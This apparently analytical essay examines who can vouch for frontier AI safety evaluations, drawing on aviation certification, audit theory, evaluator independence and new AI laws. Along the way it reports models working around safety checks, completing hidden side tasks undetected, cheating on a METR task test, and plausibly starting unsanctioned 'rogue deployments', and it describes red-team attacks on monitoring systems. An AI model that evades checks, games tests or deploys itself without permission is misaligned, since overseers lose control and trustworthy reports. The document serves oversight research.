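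The same document shows a developer resolving doubt in the other direction. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful could run online influence campaigns. The model scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. That objection is fair, since real people may be harder to influence. But OpenAI acted on cyberattacks because it could not rule out the danger, and by that standard Anthropic's result would also be a reason for precautions.

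Outsiders can judge a margin only if they know what result would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision that followed Anthropic's biology tests but criticizes the tests for leaving this unclear. Expert teams worked on two scientific problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's plan in the series has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time estimate suggests that the model helps a lot, while the feasibility scores suggest a clear limit to that help. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. If no such number is specified, a company can keep accepting small increases without ever finding a reason to stop.

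Developers also watch what their models do in use. OpenAI says it monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does on a task, including its written reasoning, and that a model must pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it. Monitoring observes real use, so for the use it covers, nobody has to judge whether test conditions are similar enough to real ones. It also catches rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about 90% of the time, while a million real conversations are almost certain to include it.

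When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found that the model worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, apparently to finish the user's task. Anthropic also reported no signs of deliberate underperformance or long-term deception from this monitoring, but here too the miss rate is unknown. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the company's most capable models at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

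AISI has found the same problem more widely. Its researchers track the properties that make it possible to catch AI agents misbehaving, such as whether their written reasoning reveals what they are doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Monitoring is still valuable, but it may be missing a larger share of misbehavior just as companies rely on it more.

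Monitoring can also detect misuse too late to prevent harm. A company can suspend the account of someone who used its model to attack a network, but it can't take back the data they already stole.

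## Who can vouch for safety evaluations

A regulator, executive or customer who reads that a model's risk is "low" usually hasn't seen the transcripts, the failed runs or the arguments among the people who reached that conclusion. Some have already built plans around the model. Like MacKenzie's missile planners, they are in the position where the certainty trough predicts too much confidence. This is an inference, because the best evidence for the trough in AI comes from people judging a model's answers or their own working speed, not from readers of safety reports.

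Readers with no stake in a model are often wary of claims about its safety. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the US public and 55% of AI experts had little or no trust that companies would handle AI responsibly. But wary readers can't check a safety report any better than trusting ones, so both depend on someone who has seen the evaluation work.

### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

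In 1990 an official of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new airliners in the United States, told a conference that the agency "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of aviation safety". *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) explains that the agency cannot do so because safety tests depend on judgements that outsiders are badly placed to make. Before engineers fire a bird into an engine, for example, somebody has to decide which part is most vulnerable, and people who have worked on that engine for years can do this better than a government inspector.

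The FAA appoints engineers to act on its behalf, although aircraft manufacturers employ them. These engineers usually have 15 to 20 years' experience and work on the aircraft they assess. In 1980 there were about three of them for every member of the FAA's certification staff, and by 1992 there were 11. In 1993, Congress's auditors concluded that the FAA was delegating 90 to 95% of its regulatory activities.

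The FAA's own staff mostly judge the engineers, learning through constant contact which ones are careful and whose doubts their colleagues take seriously. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation and finds it elsewhere too. One oil industry regulator described asking contractors not to replace key people without consulting the regulator first.

The conflict of interest is obvious, but several official reviews dismissed it on the grounds that crashes ruin manufacturers. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled their options to buy the DC-10, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but points out that manufacturers' survival also depends on selling new designs. Later events supported that doubt when two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and a 2020 report by the House transportation committee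 found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on safety concerns.

AI regulators will likewise have to rely on laboratory staff, because those staff know the models best. But the FAA's appointed engineers answer to the agency as well as to their employer, while a laboratory's evaluators generally answer only to the laboratory. Laboratory teams also change quickly, which would force a regulator to learn again whom to trust. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, Microsoft closed its Ethics & Society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety work.

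### Comfort without insight

The accounting scholar Michael Power is less hopeful about indirect checks. In *The Audit Society* (1999), he argues that governments turned to audits because voters and politicians demanded accountability, but that auditors often cannot deliver what people expect. They tend to examine an organisation's controls (its procedures, records and signatures) rather than the work itself, so the organisation puts effort into being easy to audit. A school might keep perfect records of lesson plans whether or not the lessons are good.

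Power's argument is general, and some audits do find serious faults. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers criticisms of the thesis with a model of how the audit trail (the records people create so that others can check them) itself shapes an organisation.

An auditor could confirm that an AI company ran every test in its safety framework, obtained the right signatures and stored the results, even if the tests missed a dangerous ability.

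How much an auditor's approval should raise a reader's confidence depends mainly on how often the auditor would reject an unsound report. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a safety report's conclusion is sound. If the auditor approves 95% of sound reports and 90% of unsound ones, an approval raises that figure only to 81%. If the auditor instead approves only 30% of the unsound ones, it rises to 93%, but the reader can't tell from the approval alone which rate applies.

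Downer and Power both describe checkers who don't examine the technology directly, but differ on how much these checkers can learn. The FAA's staff hear rumours and private doubts that engineers would never put in a file. An auditor who visits once a year with a checklist mostly sees documents the company prepared for the visit. This is a reason to give AI evaluators long contact with laboratory staff, although it also makes it harder for evaluators to publish something that will embarrass those staff.

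### The record behind an airliner

Aviation regulators commonly require a critical system to run for an average of a billion hours between failures. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, notes that one unit would have to run without failing for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate this. Engineers instead test the parts and calculate how unlikely a part and its backup are to fail together. The calculation assumes that they fail independently, which nobody can fully test.

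Downer argues instead that the predictions come true because new airliners closely resemble old ones, so regulators already know roughly how reliable they will be, and because the industry investigates each crash and corrects the design. Concorde was an exception, because so much of its design was new. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, which Downer says made it about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. A single crash gives a very rough estimate, and the true rate could have been anywhere from about one in 9,000 flights to one in two million. But this uncertainty also supports Downer's argument, because Concorde made too few flights for regulators to know how safe it was, while the Boeing 737 made about 232 million over the same period.

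AI companies collect experience much faster than Concorde's operators did. If 100 million people use a model for an hour a day, they use it for a billion hours in ten days. Companies can therefore learn a lot about common failures, but the record soon goes out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took over AISI's hardest simulated network, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in every run it finished. A regulator would have learned very little about what Astra could do to a network from years of harmless use of Sol.

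AI failures can also be harder to detect than airliner crashes, because a company may never notice that its model deceived somebody. METR wants outsiders to study the failures that companies do notice. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing a developer's internal incidents and checking whether training may be hiding evidence of worse ones. This would be the nearest thing in AI to a crash investigation, though its lessons may not stay useful for as long, because the next model may fail differently.

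### Who tests, and on what terms

Laboratory staff have the best access and the most time, since they can test a model throughout its development. They also work for the company that earns money from a release and is the only organisation that can simply decide to postpone it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, describes how the company's own tests informed its decision to release the model with a particular level of safeguards.

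METR is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. It says it has never accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, but that it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. It also receives some money from AISI and from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates* page, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR could therefore lose a company's goodwill without financial trouble, but it would also lose access to that company's unreleased models.

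The terms of that access vary. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR thinks it reasonable for companies to check such reports for confidential details. OpenAI approved the post even though METR described cheating by the model and could not settle on a score. This is some evidence that OpenAI did not use the review to bury bad news, but readers would not see a report that it had refused to approve.

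METR got better terms from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered one month. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

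The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they could remove private information about themselves. Until they had approved any such information for publication, they could also withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR mentioned removals only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR disclosed all this itself and stands by its conclusions. Readers can reasonably trust the overall finding, but a lack of criticism of a company does not show that METR judged it favorably.

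Short visits can still find faults. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and in October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety group. Both exercises found new weaknesses. If they had found none, three weeks would have been too short to show the systems were secure.

By contrast, Apollo Research, which also tests AI models for companies, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses work if the payment depends on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't work on that company's evaluation. These rules stop clients from paying for a particular result,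 but an evaluator may still hope for the next contract, as accountants do when they audit the firms that hire them. Apollo also keeps new projects private by default and removes sensitive information from what it publishes.

Governments can pay for tests without charging anyone. AISI was able to spend five months on its hardest network, test models there without their safeguards, and disclose an error in its own setup. But its access to models depends on agreements with companies. The British government said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute is not a regulator. Its US counterpart, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, also began by testing models under voluntary agreements, including ones OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024.

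| Evaluator | Access | Time | Funding | Who controls publication | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Nearly everything | Throughout development | The company | The company | They advise the executives who decide |
| METR | Whatever each company agrees to | From ten working days to about a month in recent projects | Donations and some public money | METR, but companies can remove secrets and sometimes must approve the text | None |
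| Apollo Research | Whatever each client agrees to | Varies by contract | Mostly fees for its evaluations | Apollo, within confidentiality limits | None |
| UK and US institutes | Voluntary agreements | Some tests before release and some after | Taxes | The institutes, within their agreements | They can only try to persuade the company |

These evaluators are less independent than they appear in the table. AISI helps fund METR and works with it, and all of them depend on the laboratories for access to unreleased models. Agreement between them is stronger evidence than a single company's claim, but weaker than agreement between fully independent evaluators.

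### Duties to publish, to report and to be checked

AI laws include duties to publish safety policies, report incidents to the authorities, and admit outside inspectors. These duties offer different levels of protection, much as a hygiene policy posted in a restaurant window protects customers less than an inspection of the kitchen.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the state laws in California and New York, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An August 2026 article in The Next Web describes the European Commission's new powers.

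| Law | Publish | Report | Be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework | Serious safety incidents within 15 days | No annual outside audit |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Serious safety incidents within 72 hours | No annual outside audit |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two states | Similar to the other two states | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
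| The EU's AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | A summary of the training data | Serious incidents, for the models with the greatest risks | The Commission can evaluate models itself |

A published framework lets outsiders compare what a company does with what it promised, but the company chooses what to promise. Incident reports show what went wrong only after it has happened and someone has noticed. Of these duties, only an outside check could find a problem the company has missed or kept quiet about.

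California's law also protects employees who raise safety concerns. This could help regulators judge the people as well as the documents, because an employee can tell them that colleagues doubted a test. However, whistleblowers choose to report problems, while the FAA's appointed engineers are required to report them to the agency.

The Commission can impose much heavier penalties than New York can. In New York, a first violation can cost a company up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the law starts to apply. The Commission can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which gives it a power over releases that the evaluators lack.

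The European Commission needs tests it can trust, because the AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre writing in a personal capacity, reviewed about 100 studies of problems with benchmarks. Their paper, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), concludes that people trust benchmarks too much. It cites evidence that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with a model's general ability, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one. The review includes only studies that criticise benchmarks, so it can't show what share of benchmarks are bad.

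The yearly audits in Illinois will also be slow compared with AI development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an annual audit that examined only the latest model could miss several others. Auditing the whole company would reduce this problem. METR's *June 2026 progress report* argues that periodic assessments of a company are much more promising for finding risks from misaligned AI than tests of one model at its public release. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a test at release may come too late. METR ran a second assessment of this kind between August and October.

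### Making a check worth more

The easiest improvement is to publish the conditions of a test. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted its cheating as failure and more than 270 hours, which is outside the range METR considers reliable, if METR counted it as success. A reader who saw either number without the scoring rule would learn almost nothing. According to METR's *Careers* page, the organization has contributed to two standards for evaluation methods, STREAM and AEF-1.

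Openness can put honest companies at a disadvantage, though. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its model's weaknesses reveals them to competitors, regulators and people who want to sue, while a company that writes little avoids this. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary disclosure, but a weaker one against requiring every large company to disclose the same things.

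Transcripts would help outsiders check whether a model cheated, misunderstood the task or ran out of time. Publishing all of them would be a mistake, because some contain working attacks or private data, and future models might learn test answers from them. Companies could instead show them to evaluators in confidence. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, the strictest of which keeps information from most of its own staff. Transcripts shared this way could still be stolen. METR also disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

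An evaluator who has seen the redacted parts of a safety report can tell readers whether they matter. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two drafts, published an account of its process, and promised to update its review if changes in the final public version affected its opinion. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to rely only on Anthropic's judgement about what to redact.

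Companies could also state in advance which result would make them delay a release or strengthen safeguards, and give an outsider a copy of those terms. This would answer Mowshowitz's complaint that nobody knew what score on Anthropic's biology tests would have changed the company's decision. A fixed threshold can be wrong, particularly if a model develops an ability that the testers did not foresee. The company should then be free to change the threshold, but only if it publishes the old one, the new one and its reason for the change.

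Disagreement is also useful if readers can see it. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. The evaluator METR replied in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The objection shows that METR will withhold its approval, which makes its approval more credible on other occasions. It doesn't mean that the risk was high, since a poor argument can have a correct conclusion.

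Certification would go further by turning an expert's judgement into a mark that any buyer can recognise. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare AI to a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones and so won't pay extra for quality. They cite a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The proposed certificate would require independent evidence of good results in real use, as well as safe behaviour in tests.

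Certification would suit a system that reads medical scans, because doctors can compare thousands of its readings with what later happened to the patients. It would work much less well for rare catastrophes, since a certifier would have to wait for the harm or infer its probability from tests. A certificate can also create the false confidence it is supposed to prevent, because buyers may read "certified" as "safe" and forget which version, use and safeguards the certifier examined. An expiry date and a short list of what the certifier did not test would reduce this danger, though many buyers will look only at the mark.

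Finding qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than paying them. If a full annual audit cost $5 million (an invented figure), a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on it, and the largest laboratories would spend a far smaller share. METR's website lists fewer than 30 technical staff, and many people with similar skills work for the laboratories they would have to audit. If Illinois needs more auditors by 2028 than there are people who understand the models, accounting and consulting firms may fill the gap with checklists, as Power would expect. Placing outsiders inside laboratories for a few weeks, as METR did with the monitoring teams, would train more auditors, but only if the companies keep allowing it.
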